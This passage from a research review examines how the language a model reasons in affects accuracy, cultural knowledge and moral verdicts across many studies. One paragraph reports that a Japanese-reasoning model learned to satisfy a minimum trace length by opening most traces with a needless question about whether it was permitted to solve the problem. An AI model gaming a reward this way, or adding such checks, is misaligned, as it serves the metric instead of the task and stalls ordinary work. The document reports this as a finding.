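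In the Munich study, prefilling lowered accuracy on Yoruba questions in all eight models, by between 2 and 22 points compared with an instruction that the models mostly did not follow. The smaller models sometimes fell well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that many of their forced traces never reached a usable answer. But forcing raised accuracy on Bengali questions from 51% to 65% in Qwen3-32B and from 51% to 62% in a 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, although both had reasoned almost entirely in another language before. Hindi scores also rose in both models. These gains do not fit the rule that a model does best in English.

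### The language of a trace and the quality of its content

A Swahili trace may lead to a wrong answer because the reasoning in it is bad or because the model uses Swahili text poorly when it answers. The Munich researchers separated these two causes by swapping traces in the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on the 250 MGSM school problems. They gave the model its own traces, traces it had written about the same problems in other languages, and traces translated into English with Google Translate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the combinations.

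| Trace given to the model | Swahili question | English question |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Swahili | 26 | 33 |
| Written in Swahili, then translated into English | 28 | 35 |
| Written in English | 85 | 86 |
| Written in Chinese | 87 | 87 |

Translating the Swahili traces into English raised accuracy by only zero to three points across the 11 question languages. Replacing the Swahili trace with one the model had written in Chinese raised accuracy on Swahili questions by 61 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the content of the Swahili traces, which translation couldn't fix.

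The paper claims that translating traces into English usually helps for both Swahili and Telugu, but its figures support this only for Swahili. Translated Telugu traces gave lower accuracy than the originals with ten of the eleven question languages, typically by three or four points. Machine translation may have introduced errors, and with 250 problems, a two-point gap is five answers. The language in which the model reads a finished trace seems to have little effect on accuracy.

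The reasoning language could still matter a lot. A translated trace keeps every mistake the model made while writing in Swahili, so the experiment can't show how the model would have done if it had reasoned in English from the start. Tam and colleagues tested this on the same distilled 14B model, with harder problems. The model solved 52.4% of the Swahili problems when it reasoned in English and 14.6% when it reasoned in Swahili. Both results would make sense if the language affects what the model works out while writing a trace much more than how it reads the finished trace.

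The question language also had a small effect in the swaps. Given the same Swahili traces, the model answered 26% of questions correctly when they were in Swahili and 33% when they were in English. The model saw both the question and the trace, and apparently it could sometimes correct a bad trace when it understood the question better.

### Do answers depend on the trace?

All of this assumes that the model uses its trace. If it settled on an answer before writing anything, the language of the trace could hardly affect that answer. The Munich researchers tested the assumption on the MGSM problems by damaging traces that they had forced into each language. In one test they deleted a continuous third of the trace and asked for the answer. In another they changed a number in the trace's last sentence. A model that relies on its trace should do worse in both tests, and in the second it should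 often copy the false number.

The distilled R1 models did rely on their traces, and more on the last sentence than on the last third as a whole. Changing the final number lowered the distilled 32B model's accuracy by 57 to 67 points in most languages, but by only 16 points in English. The model gave the false number as its answer on 12% of problems in English and 40% to 61% in the other ten languages. One explanation is that it has more confidence in its English reasoning and so detects the mismatch. But the distilled 7B model copied the false number about as often in English as in other languages, and the 70B Llama model copied it less often in Chinese (7%) than in English (24%).

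Smaller distilled models depended more on the last third of the reasoning trace, while larger ones were more sensitive to losing earlier parts. In many cases the larger models reached the right answer without the last third, which suggests that some of the computation was hidden or that the answer was already implicit in the first two-thirds.

By contrast, the two Qwen3 models almost never copied the false number, but they lost 72% to 89% of their correct answers when the last third of the trace was missing. The Munich researchers suspect that the test problems were in Qwen3's training data. That explanation fits poorly with the lost answers, because a model that had memorized them would not need the end of the trace. Another possibility is that Qwen3 took the correct figure from earlier lines and used it instead of the altered one.

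These tests show that changing the trace can change the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the language of the trace has a way to affect the answer. They do not show how strongly the trace affects the verdict on a dilemma. The last sentence of a mathematics trace usually contains the answer, which is easy to copy. A trace about a family quarrel may weigh both sides for a page before favoring one, and nobody in these studies tried deleting the sentence where that happens.

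### What reasoning in English loses

Reasoning in English can introduce errors when the question is in another language, because the model has to carry the question's meaning across. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*. They used school mathematics questions from MGSM, extended to Hindi, Malayalam and Danish, and difficult science questions from GPQA in Danish and five languages of India. They set the reasoning language by requesting it in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) and starting the trace with a translation of "Ok, let me think step by step" into that language. English reasoning generally produced more correct answers, and its lead was larger on the science questions than on the mathematics.

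One example is a Hindi word problem about Mike, who has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The remaining pen pals each send him two five-page letters a week, and he does the same in return. He needs six minutes per page, and the question is how many hours a week he spends writing. QwQ-32B, reasoning in Hindi, calculated that three people times two letters times five pages is 30 pages, or 180 minutes, and correctly answered three hours. When it reasoned in English, it took the Hindi sentence about the letters to mean that Mike sends two in all, expressed uncertainty about what he does in return, and answered two hours.

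Saji and colleagues then estimated how many of the wrong answers from English reasoning came from translation errors. They had GPT-4o mini read each failed English trace and decide whether the reasoning model had left out or mistranslated something in the question. On MGSM, it attributed 77% of errors to translation for languages with little training text and 30% for languages with a lot. On GPQA the range was narrower, from 44% down to 33%.

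These are shares of the wrong answers only, so English could still be the better choice overall. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when it reasons in English and 70 when it reasons in Hindi, and translation causes half of the 20 English errors. Reasoning in Hindi might fix some of those ten errors, but the model would still get more questions wrong overall. The estimate also depends on the judge, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with native speakers 77% of the time on 150 examples in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.54. This is moderate agreement, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

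Saji and colleagues say reasoning in the question's language would have avoided these errors, but the judge checked only for mistranslation, not whether the same model understood the question when it reasoned in Hindi. A model that misreads a Hindi sentence while translating it may well misread it without translating. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) attributes most of the difference between languages to failures of understanding, which often leave visible signs in the trace. The Swahili figures from Tam and colleagues fit this explanation, since most of the loss was there before the reasoning language changed.

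Translation errors may be a more serious risk for moral questions than for arithmetic. A reader can spot a mistranslation in the pen-pal problem, which depends on one distributive phrase, because the answer is wrong. A dilemma can depend on a term of address, on how bluntly someone refused a request, or on a word for a family duty that has no English equivalent. If an English trace loses the nuance of any of these, the verdict may change with no wrong answer to reveal the error.

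### Newer and larger models

The studies so far used open models from 2025, most of them with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Larger models lose a smaller share of their accuracy when an experimenter forces the language, at least within one family. Qi and colleagues found that the distilled R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters lost about half of their correct answers on AIME, while the 32B model lost a third. The 32B model still lost more percentage points than the 1.5B model, which had fewer correct answers to begin with. Size doesn't explain all of the variation between models. In mathematics tests by Tam and colleagues, English reasoning had an average advantage of 26.8 points for the 8B Llama model, but 5.4 points for QwQ-32B and 11.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, two models of similar size from the same company.

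In *DeepSEA*, the most recent study, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics, science and other tasks in 12 Southeast Asian languages. On the mathematics and science questions, they told each model to reason in the language of the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MGSM. The last column averages the results for eight languages with little training text, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese.

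| Model | English | Eight low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 |

The three commercial models from 2026 lose three or four points, while the small open model from 2024 loses 57. The commercial models' science scores fall by about two points or less. These small losses are not yet evidence that the newest models reason well in Lao, because Han and colleagues did not report which language the traces were in. A model that received the instruction in Lao, reasoned in English and answered in Lao would get the same score. Scores on the school problems are also close to the maximum, and in the older studies accuracy fell mainly on hard questions.

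Han and colleagues also compared an English prompt that asked for reasoning in English with a prompt in the question's language that asked for reasoning in that language. The English prompt did as well or better throughout, and its advantage was larger in science than in mathematics and larger for languages with less training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on mathematics with both prompts. The prompts differ in the language of both the instructions and the reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning language.

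*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows that turning on reasoning narrowed the gap between English and other question languages in Qwen3 models of every size tested, though the study did not vary the reasoning language. Models trained to reason in other languages lose little accuracy on average, 1.3 to 4.1 points in *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) and 1.9 to 3.5 points in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026). The double-digit losses from 2025 therefore describe models forced to reason in languages they had seldom practised reasoning in. They are a poor guide to how current models will perform, especially in Chinese, in which many models have had plenty of practice.

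### From wrong answers to changed verdicts

Every figure above comes from questions with an answer key. When a dilemma has none, a tester who forces the reasoning language can see that the verdict changed but not why. The change may reflect a loss of ability, such as losing track of who said what to whom, or the model may have followed the story perfectly and given more weight to loyalty.

Suppose that forcing the language does nothing except confuse the model on a share q of the dilemmas, where it then gives a verdict at random. Half of those verdicts will flip, so the flip rate is q/2. If the model condemned a share p of the posters before, the expected net shift is q(½ − p). With p at 70% and q at 10%, about 5 verdicts in 100 flip, but the percentage of "wrong" verdicts falls by only 2 points. Confusion of this kind produces many flips and a small net shift, always towards an even split.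 A shift away from an even split, or one nearly as large as the flip rate, needs another explanation.

However, confusion could also shift verdicts in one direction. A model that misses the details of a story may fall back on the verdict most common in its training, without any change in how it weighs moral considerations. A tester also can't estimate q directly from the accuracy figures, because exam questions and family quarrels make different demands. The 3-point drop on MMLU when models reason in Chinese suggests that confusion should be rare on Chinese dilemmas, and the 13.5-point drop for Swahili suggests that it could be common on Swahili ones. Qi and colleagues leave open whether their trade-off extends to everyday common sense or legal argument.

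The effect of the reasoning language also depends on the task. Tam and colleagues ran two tests that are closer to judgment than mathematics is. The first measured how often models gave harmful replies to 2,000 prompts that had set off OpenAI's moderation filter. With Russian prompts, the rate was 16.1% after a Russian opening and 11.5% after an English one, but for the other six languages the difference was a point or less, and its direction varied. The second used questions about customs in different countries, and native-language reasoning helped by an average of 1.0 point in Southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. These effects are small, and the paper's abstract makes a stronger case for native reasoning than the figures support. But neither test showed the steady advantage for English that the same models had in mathematics.

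An experimenter could partly make up for the lack of an answer key by asking factual questions about each story, such as who paid the rent or whether the sister had agreed beforehand, because these have right answers in every language. If a model answers them correctly in both reasoning languages but still reverses its verdict, confusion is a much less likely explanation for the reversal.

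## Training models to reason in the user's language

Models lose accuracy when forced to reason in a particular language, and much of that loss seems to come from a lack of practice. In 2026 several groups trained models to reason in the user's language, and some also measured how this affected the models' answers to moral questions.

### How much accuracy practice recovers

A fair test needs two models whose training differs only in the language of their reasoning traces. Lasbordes and colleagues built such pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained to answer as a chatbot or write long traces. In each of five languages, both models trained on the same questions and answers, about ten billion tokens in all. One learned from traces in the language of the question and the other from English traces.

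Lasbordes and colleagues then averaged the results of tests in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The models that reasoned in the question's language trailed their partners by 1.9 points in Spanish, 2.7 in French, 3.1 in German and Chinese, and 3.5 in Swahili. The gap was widest in competition mathematics, where it reached 12 points in Swahili. The non-English traces were machine translations of English ones. Translation errors would mostly harm the models trained on those traces, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper limits.

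As training grew from 100 million to ten billion tokens, the Swahili model's average score rose from 38.7% to 60.4%, while that of a model trained wholly in English rose from 62.6% to 71.5%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from difficulty understanding the question rather than from reasoning, since the Swahili model scored 5.5 points higher when it read the questions in English but still reasoned in Swahili.

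Lasbordes and colleagues also copied ten of the English model's 36 layers, all from the middle, into the French model. The hybrid still reasoned in French, and on French questions it closed 89% of the gap between the French model and the model that reasoned in English. Copying a slightly narrower band of layers into the Chinese model closed 27% of the corresponding gap. Middle layers from the Chinese or German model did not improve the French model. So the English model seems to have learned something about reasoning that also helps a model reason in French.

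Dobler and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. A model earned a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus half that size if the trace behind that answer was in the requested language. On average, models rewarded for English traces did only slightly better than those rewarded for traces in the problem's language. Their advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Japanese or Chinese, and the averages hide some failures. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Swahili problems got worse at easy mathematics when rewarded for Swahili traces but improved when rewarded for English ones. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding models for matching the question's language made them more consistent but less accurate, especially in languages with little training text.

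Small amounts of training do much less. Lin and Jurgens trained three models on six kinds of exercise in seven languages, using one million tokens per language. Training on reasoning traces in the question's language barely changed how the models mixed languages. Translation exercises, which contained no reasoning, did change it, and they raised accuracy in low-resource languages by about 1.7 points. Across 80,532 responses, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when English dominated the trace as when the prompt's language did. Lasbordes and colleagues used about ten thousand times as much training per language. Their results are compatible with this apparent evidence against native-language reasoning if models need a lot of training before they reason well in a new language.

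### A model that always reasons in Japanese

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Yuu Jinnai of the Tokyo company CyberAgent trained a model called CAT-Thinking to reason in Japanese whatever language the user writes in. Jinnai started from Swallow, a version of Qwen-3-8B that had been further trained on a large amount of Japanese text and could already follow instructions and reason in English.

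The first stage was a supervised warm start, in which the model learned to imitate examples. Jinnai took worked solutions in mathematics and programming, used an open OpenAI model to translate the reasoning traces into Japanese, and trained Swallow to write a Japanese trace followed by an answer. Jinnai stopped this stage early so that Swallow would learn the format and the language without getting into the habit of copying translated English reasoning.

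The next two stages used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that Dobler and colleagues also used. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and GRPO reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This is a serious problem for a small model when the reward is hard to earn, because all its attempts may fail.

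Jinnai therefore began with a permissive reward that gave separate credit for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly, so an attempt with a wrong answer could still earn something for its Japanese trace. The warm start also helped here, reducing the average share of training batches with no differences in reward from 58% to less than 7%. Once the model followed the format reliably, Jinnai switched to a strict reward that required the answer to be both correct and precisely formatted. Rewards fell below zero at the switch and then recovered.

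CAT-Thinking reasoned in Japanese on every question in all eight tests, including five with English questions. Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a script used only for Japanese. An English trace that quotes a Japanese phrase would also count, but the sample traces from CAT-Thinking are in Japanese throughout. By this measure, Swallow reasoned in Japanese on 53% to 73% of the Japanese questions and hardly ever on English ones.

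Jinnai also trained the original Qwen3-8B with the warm start and the permissive reward, but without the extra Japanese pretraining. After 15,000 steps it still reasoned in English. Only six of 192 traces contained any Japanese, and those were for tasks that explicitly asked for a Japanese explanation. Swallow had reached 100% Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps. A reward can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, so Dobler and colleagues rewarded a language only if at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces used it. For Qwen3-8B, the only languages besides English that passed were Chinese, German and Russian.

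Jinnai concludes that the Japanese pretraining and the language reward were both necessary, which may be true for this training method but not in general. Lasbordes and colleagues got French and Swahili reasoning traces from a Qwen base model with no extra pretraining, by giving it far more examples to imitate.

The finished model was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English tests but trailed them on Japanese mathematics and science questions. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English, even though the reasoning traces were in Japanese.

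Training also gave CAT-Thinking habits unrelated to Japanese. About 85% of its traces on mathematics, science and programming questions began by asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai attributes this to the permissive reward, which required a trace of at least ten tokens, a minimum the model could easily meet with such a sentence. Its traces were also short, probably because training capped their length. On one biology question that both models answered correctly, CAT-Thinking wrote 1,646 characters and Qwen-3-8B wrote 11,963, although Japanese needs fewer characters than English to say the same thing. If a model with these habits gave a different moral verdict from one that reasons in English, the habits could be the cause rather than the language.

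### Moral scores after Japanese training

Jinnai tested whether a model that reasons in Japanese does better on questions about Japanese norms, using 3,992 true-or-false moral scenarios from everyday life in Japan. For comparison, Jinnai also had the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS translated into Japanese and used it as a second test. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote the original. A third test, Jubaku, covers cultural bias. The table gives the scores in percent.

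| Test | Qwen-3-8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese commonsense morality | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| ETHICS, translated into Japanese | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow, the model it was built from, on the American and British scenarios as well as the Japanese ones, so Jinnai thinks its social judgment declined generally. The training was mostly mathematics, programming and logic, and the model may have lost some of its knowledge of social life as a result. Jinnai recommends including cultural and safety material in reasoning training.

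This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from an effect of the reasoning language, because CAT-Thinking differs from Swallow in both its training and the language of its traces. Giving a copy of Swallow the same training, but with a reward for English traces, would help separate the two. If its moral scores fell as far as CAT-Thinking's, the subject matter of the training would be the cause.

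The difference between Qwen-3-8B and Swallow is more striking than the one between Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow scored 17.5 points higher than Qwen-3-8B on Japanese morality but only 3 points higher on translated ETHICS. Swallow's developers changed more than its pretraining, but a gain concentrated on Japanese scenarios suggests that the model learned Japanese norms from Japanese text. A model's training text seems to affect these scores much more than the language it reasons in.

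### Dilemmas with an answer key

Moral dilemmas usually have no correct answer to reward. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking the model whether a character with particular values would find an action acceptable. Its benchmark, MCLASH, pairs each dilemma with descriptions of such characters. The correct answer is yes if the character gives more weight to the reason for the action, no if the character gives more weight to the opposing reason, and "ambiguous" if the character values both equally.

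One case concerns a fire chief in Oregon whose off-duty firefighters cut down 25 trees. He thought they could keep the wood and he could take some too, and the state's ethics commission reprimanded him. The character cares deeply about ethical conduct in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes, so the right answer to whether this character would accept punishing the chief is "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B wrote only about the duty to uphold standards and answered yes.

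The benchmark extends an English collection of 345 dilemmas to Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, for a total of 1,852 dilemmas and 9,260 character descriptions. A model adapted the stories to each culture instead of translating them directly, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company, and native speakers revised the results. An answer counts as correct if it follows from a character's priorities. A high score shows that a model can apply stated values to a case, but does not measure whether the model's own verdicts are right.

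Lee and colleagues score answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the model's "ambiguous" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of the truly ambiguous cases that it identifies:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 30 of 100 cases are ambiguous, and a model answers "ambiguous" 20 times and is right 12 times, its precision is 12/20 (0.6), its recall is 12/30 (0.4), and its F1 is 0.48. Macro F1 repeats this for "yes" and "no" and averages the three results, so a model can't score well by ignoring one kind of answer. On the Chinese dilemmas, with its reasoning trace forced into Chinese, Qwen3-4B was right on 89.6% of the clear cases but only 6.4% of the ambiguous ones, and its macro F1 was 57.7 out of 100.

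The MET method has two steps. The model first receives a list of 37 moral grounds and chooses those that suit the dilemma. The list includes ethical theories such as care ethics and utilitarianism, sources of authority such as institutions or agreement, and ways of handling conflict or uncertainty. The model then reasons over the chosen grounds in the language of the dilemma, which a prefill enforces. Prompting alone was unreliable. It left Qwen3-4B's average on MCLASH almost unchanged and lowered a Gemma model's by 3.8 points.

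MET-D adds self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs. A larger model wrote 500 new dilemmas and 2,500 character descriptions in each language, with the characters' values determining the correct answers. The model being trained attempted the dilemmas, and Lee and colleagues then trained it on only the traces that ended in the correct answer, with equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". In the final system, the original model chooses the grounds and the trained copy does the reasoning.

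The table gives macro F1 for Qwen3-4B. All the prompts and final answers were in the language shown.

| Language | No forcing | Forced by prefill | MET-D with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.65 | 64.05 | 67.00 |
| Chinese | 55.87 | 57.74 | 62.26 |
| Korean | 56.68 | 51.24 | 57.88 |
| Malay | 62.48 | 63.42 | 65.45 |
| Hindi | 52.27 | 45.66 | 50.45 |
| Average | 58.59 | 56.42 | 60.61 |

Forcing alone lowered scores by 2.17 points on average, with almost all of the loss in Korean and Hindi. Training together with forcing raised scores 2.02 points above the unforced original model. Hindi was the only language in which the unforced original model still did better, though training recovered most of the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Hindi text in the model's training data.

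The training also changed the model's default reasoning language. Without any prefill, the share of its reasoning in the language of the dilemma rose from 31% to 87%, and in Korean from 13% to 99%. This is further evidence that a Qwen model can learn to reason in a new language without extra pretraining if someone first supplies traces in that language, as the prefill did here.

The gain of 2.02 points combines the effects of the new training, the list of grounds and the change of language, so it doesn't show that native-language reasoning helps moral judgment. The same method raised scores by 2.7 points on the English dilemmas, where the reasoning was in English throughout. The training and the grounds could therefore account for the whole improvement in the other languages, and reasoning in those languages may still have lowered scores slightly. A fairer comparison would be to train a second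 copy of the model on English reasoning traces about the same Korean or Hindi dilemmas, as Lasbordes and colleagues did for mathematics.

Lee and colleagues also found that different grounds helped in different languages, and they link these differences to culture. Contractarianism, which justifies acts by what people could fairly agree to, helped in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. They offered that interpretation after the results, and another finding fits it poorly. When they trained the model in one language and tested it in another, transfer between Korean and Hindi improved results by 2.1 points, apparently because the two languages have similar grammar. Transfer between Korean and Chinese, whose cultures are closer, barely helped.

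### Letting the model choose

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to choose which language to reason in for each question. They first had a model translate 200 of its own reasoning traces into 30 languages and trained it to reason in any language named at the start of the trace. The model then answered each training question twice, reasoning once in English and once in either the question's language or a language associated with the culture the question concerned. For mathematics, the better answer was the one that matched the answer key. For cultural questions, another model judged how well each answer covered the relevant facts. Ye and colleagues discarded ties and trained the original model on the traces that led to the better answers, so it learned which language tended to work better for a given question.

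The gains were modest in mathematics and usually larger on cultural questions. On CulturalBench, which has English questions about 45 countries and regions, scores rose from 70.9% to 72.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 78.2% to 81.6% for the 14-billion one and from 81.3% to 82.0% for the 32-billion one. To measure the effect of switching itself, Ye and colleagues compared the questions that a model got right only after switching language with those it got wrong only after switching. This net benefit shrank with model size in school mathematics but stayed about the same on cultural questions. They conclude that reasoning in English cannot fully replace reasoning in the language of a culture, however large the model.

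They suggest that the advantage comes from better recall. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the training reduced the number of cultural facts per trace from 3.4 to 2.8 but raised the share that were accurate from 49% to 55%, according to GPT-5 mini. The general conclusion goes beyond the data, which cover three sizes of one model family. The largest model also gained the least overall, 0.7 points on both cultural tests.

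Other results point the other way. Lasbordes and colleagues tested their pairs on Global-PIQA, a set of commonsense questions written by native speakers, more than half of them about local customs. The models that reasoned in English scored 1.8 points higher in German, 2.1 in Spanish and 0.7 in Swahili, but 0.8 lower in Chinese and the same in French. Jinnai's model got worse on Japanese culture.

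Most of this conflict probably arises because some tests use one language throughout and others choose a language for each question. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two languages, but in each language it solves five that it misses in the other. It would score 80 using only one language and 85 if it always chose the right language for each question. A test with a fixed language would show no advantage for the local language, but a test like that of Ye and colleagues would show one.

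The tests also measure different things. Questions about food customs test factual knowledge, which a model may have learned in the local language and may recall better in it. Applying a character's values correctly depends much less on recall. And CAT-Thinking trained mostly on mathematics and programming, while x1's cultural version trained on cultural questions.

The x1 method also requires a way to tell which of two answers is better. For a family quarrel with no answer key, a developer would first have to decide which verdict to prefer, and the model would then learn to reason in whichever language produced that verdict more often.

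## What comparing moral verdicts across prompt languages can and cannot show

Most researchers who study language and moral verdicts don't control which language the model reasons in. They translate a moral question, give each version to the same model and compare the answers. They cover far more languages than the experiments that force the reasoning language, and they regularly find different verdicts in different languages. But they rarely establish which language the model reasoned in, so they can't tell whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning caused the difference.

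### Answers that can be scored

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three chat models from 2023 four dilemmas in English and six other languages. Each prompt included a policy stating which value should win, such as loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality. Because the policy determined the right answer, they could score the models' responses. GPT-4 followed the policy in 93.3% of cases in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi.

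Agarwal and colleagues also asked for the models' verdicts without a policy, which let them separate two kinds of error. They called it bias when a model kept its own verdict although the policy required the opposite, and confusion when it dropped its own verdict although the policy supported it. A confused model has probably misunderstood the question. The models made both kinds of error, to degrees that varied with the language and the dilemma. They concluded that they couldn't tell cultural differences from poor performance. They saw a hint of something more than poor performance in the models' similar patterns of bias in Hindi and Chinese, but four dilemmas are too few to settle the question.

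Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and scored them against human judgments. Two of the four datasets were originally in English: ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, which has 148 stories about breaking a rule when an exception may be justified. A third was originally in Chinese, and the researchers translated all three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, contains judgments that speakers of each language gave in that language. The models scored highest in English on both English datasets, which could be an effect of translation. But they also scored highest in English on UniMoral, with a weighted F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi.

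UniMoral makes it unlikely that bad translation explains the whole gap. But it doesn't show that models apply English norms to Hindi cases, because a model that understands Hindi poorly would also score low. The voters may also have been more evenly split in some languages than in others, and there are only 194 questions per language.

A single flip can be hard to interpret. In one example, a person has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model was asked whether this is a reasonable explanation. It answered yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and no in Arabic. Its reason in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That reason supports stopping, so the model probably misread who had decided what. It may have misread the Arabic translation, or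 read it correctly and lost track of the story while reasoning in Arabic.

### Preferences without a key

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) based *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* on the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They wrote 460 such scenarios, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models with the two options in both orders. For each language they calculated six preferences, such as how often a model spares the young over the old. The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7, depending on the model. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always saved humans over pets, but in a group of languages including Georgian and Filipino it gave animals more weight.

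Many models refuse to choose who should die, so Jin and colleagues had them complete a sentence that broke off after "it should save", which left them no room to reason before choosing. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the language of a question can change a model's immediate answer, but weak evidence about models that write thousands of words first.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one explanation for why moral verdicts differ across prompt languages. People who live with corrupt officials and unreliable courts may write about bribery and tax evasion more tolerantly, and a model could learn that tolerance along with their language. Six models rated how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali. In the first study, with 48,128 ratings, language explained less than 0.2% of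 the variance.

That figure is based on average ratings in each language, so opposite differences on different stories cancel out. Ratings of individual stories varied more between languages, with an average standard deviation of about 0.2 points. This variation was no greater for stories about institutions than for stories about friends and family.

Powdthavee suspected that naming a corrupt institution triggers the same trained response in every language, so the second study added ambiguous versions of the stories. In the explicit version of one story, a driver who pays off a police officer knows that contesting the charge is expensive and rarely works. In the ambiguous version, the outcomes vary. Ratings differed more between languages on the ambiguous stories than on private dilemmas, by about 1.1 standard deviations. But the main preregistered comparison, between ambiguous and explicit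 stories, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The differences matched the quality of countries' institutions only after Powdthavee left out Chinese, a decision made after seeing the data.

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a 2026 forum post, describes a simpler test of newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company scored topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 samples for each combination of model, topic and language. With Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and generally higher for Islam and Christianity. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were comparatively stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi. The test covers few topics and only four languages, and the author warns that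 the results don't prove that a model has a coherent set of values for each language.

### The user's language and the user's country

A prompt in Hindi suggests that the user is Indian, so a model's answer might depend on the language itself or on the user's likely nationality. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate these effects by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to both English and translated prompts. The prompts described ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and an eldest child's duty to ageing parents. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

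Switching from English to the local language, with the country stated in both cases, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.144 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.094 points more individualist, but this shift was not significant. The opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini are evidence that a language does not carry the same set of values into every model.

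These are small shifts on a five-point scale. The usual correction for testing three models lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0167, which makes Claude's result (p = 0.017) borderline and Gemini's (p = 0.034) not significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, but GPT-5.4's estimate is too close to Gemini's to show that the two models differ. The scoring may also add a language effect, because a judge might not apply the same scale to Hindi and English replies. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.575.

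### Verdicts also change within one language

Some of the verdicts that change in translation would also change if the experimenter reworded the question in the same language. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of their prompts and tested them in 14 languages on two Llama models. Two paraphrases in the same language drew the same choice 81% of the time, so about one answer in five changed with the wording alone. The models that Farid and colleagues tested answered 18% of the English-origin questions differently in English and Spanish, and 21% differently in English and Chinese. The two studies used different models and questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But because a translation is also a rewording, the figures leave open how much of the disagreement is specific to language.

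*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models by changing how a prompt presented a conflict while keeping the conflict itself the same. The models were fairly stable under superficial changes but very sensitive to the point of view from which the story was told. Any translation that shifts the apparent narrator, or makes the narrator sound more or less sympathetic, could have a similar effect.

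Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models in six languages, on up to 105 short moral stories. They asked each question both ways, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. When the models had to begin with yes or no, they leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, the share of replies taking a given side of the moral question changed by about 22 percentage points between the two wordings, and the size of the lean depended largely on the combination of model and language. An experimenter who asks only "Was this wrong?" in Korean and German could therefore mistake a difference in answering habits for a moral one.

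Answers to negative questions such as "Wasn't that wrong?" are harder to compare across languages than answers to plain ones, because languages differ in what "yes" means in reply. Huang and colleagues compared the opening yes or no with the rest of the same sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

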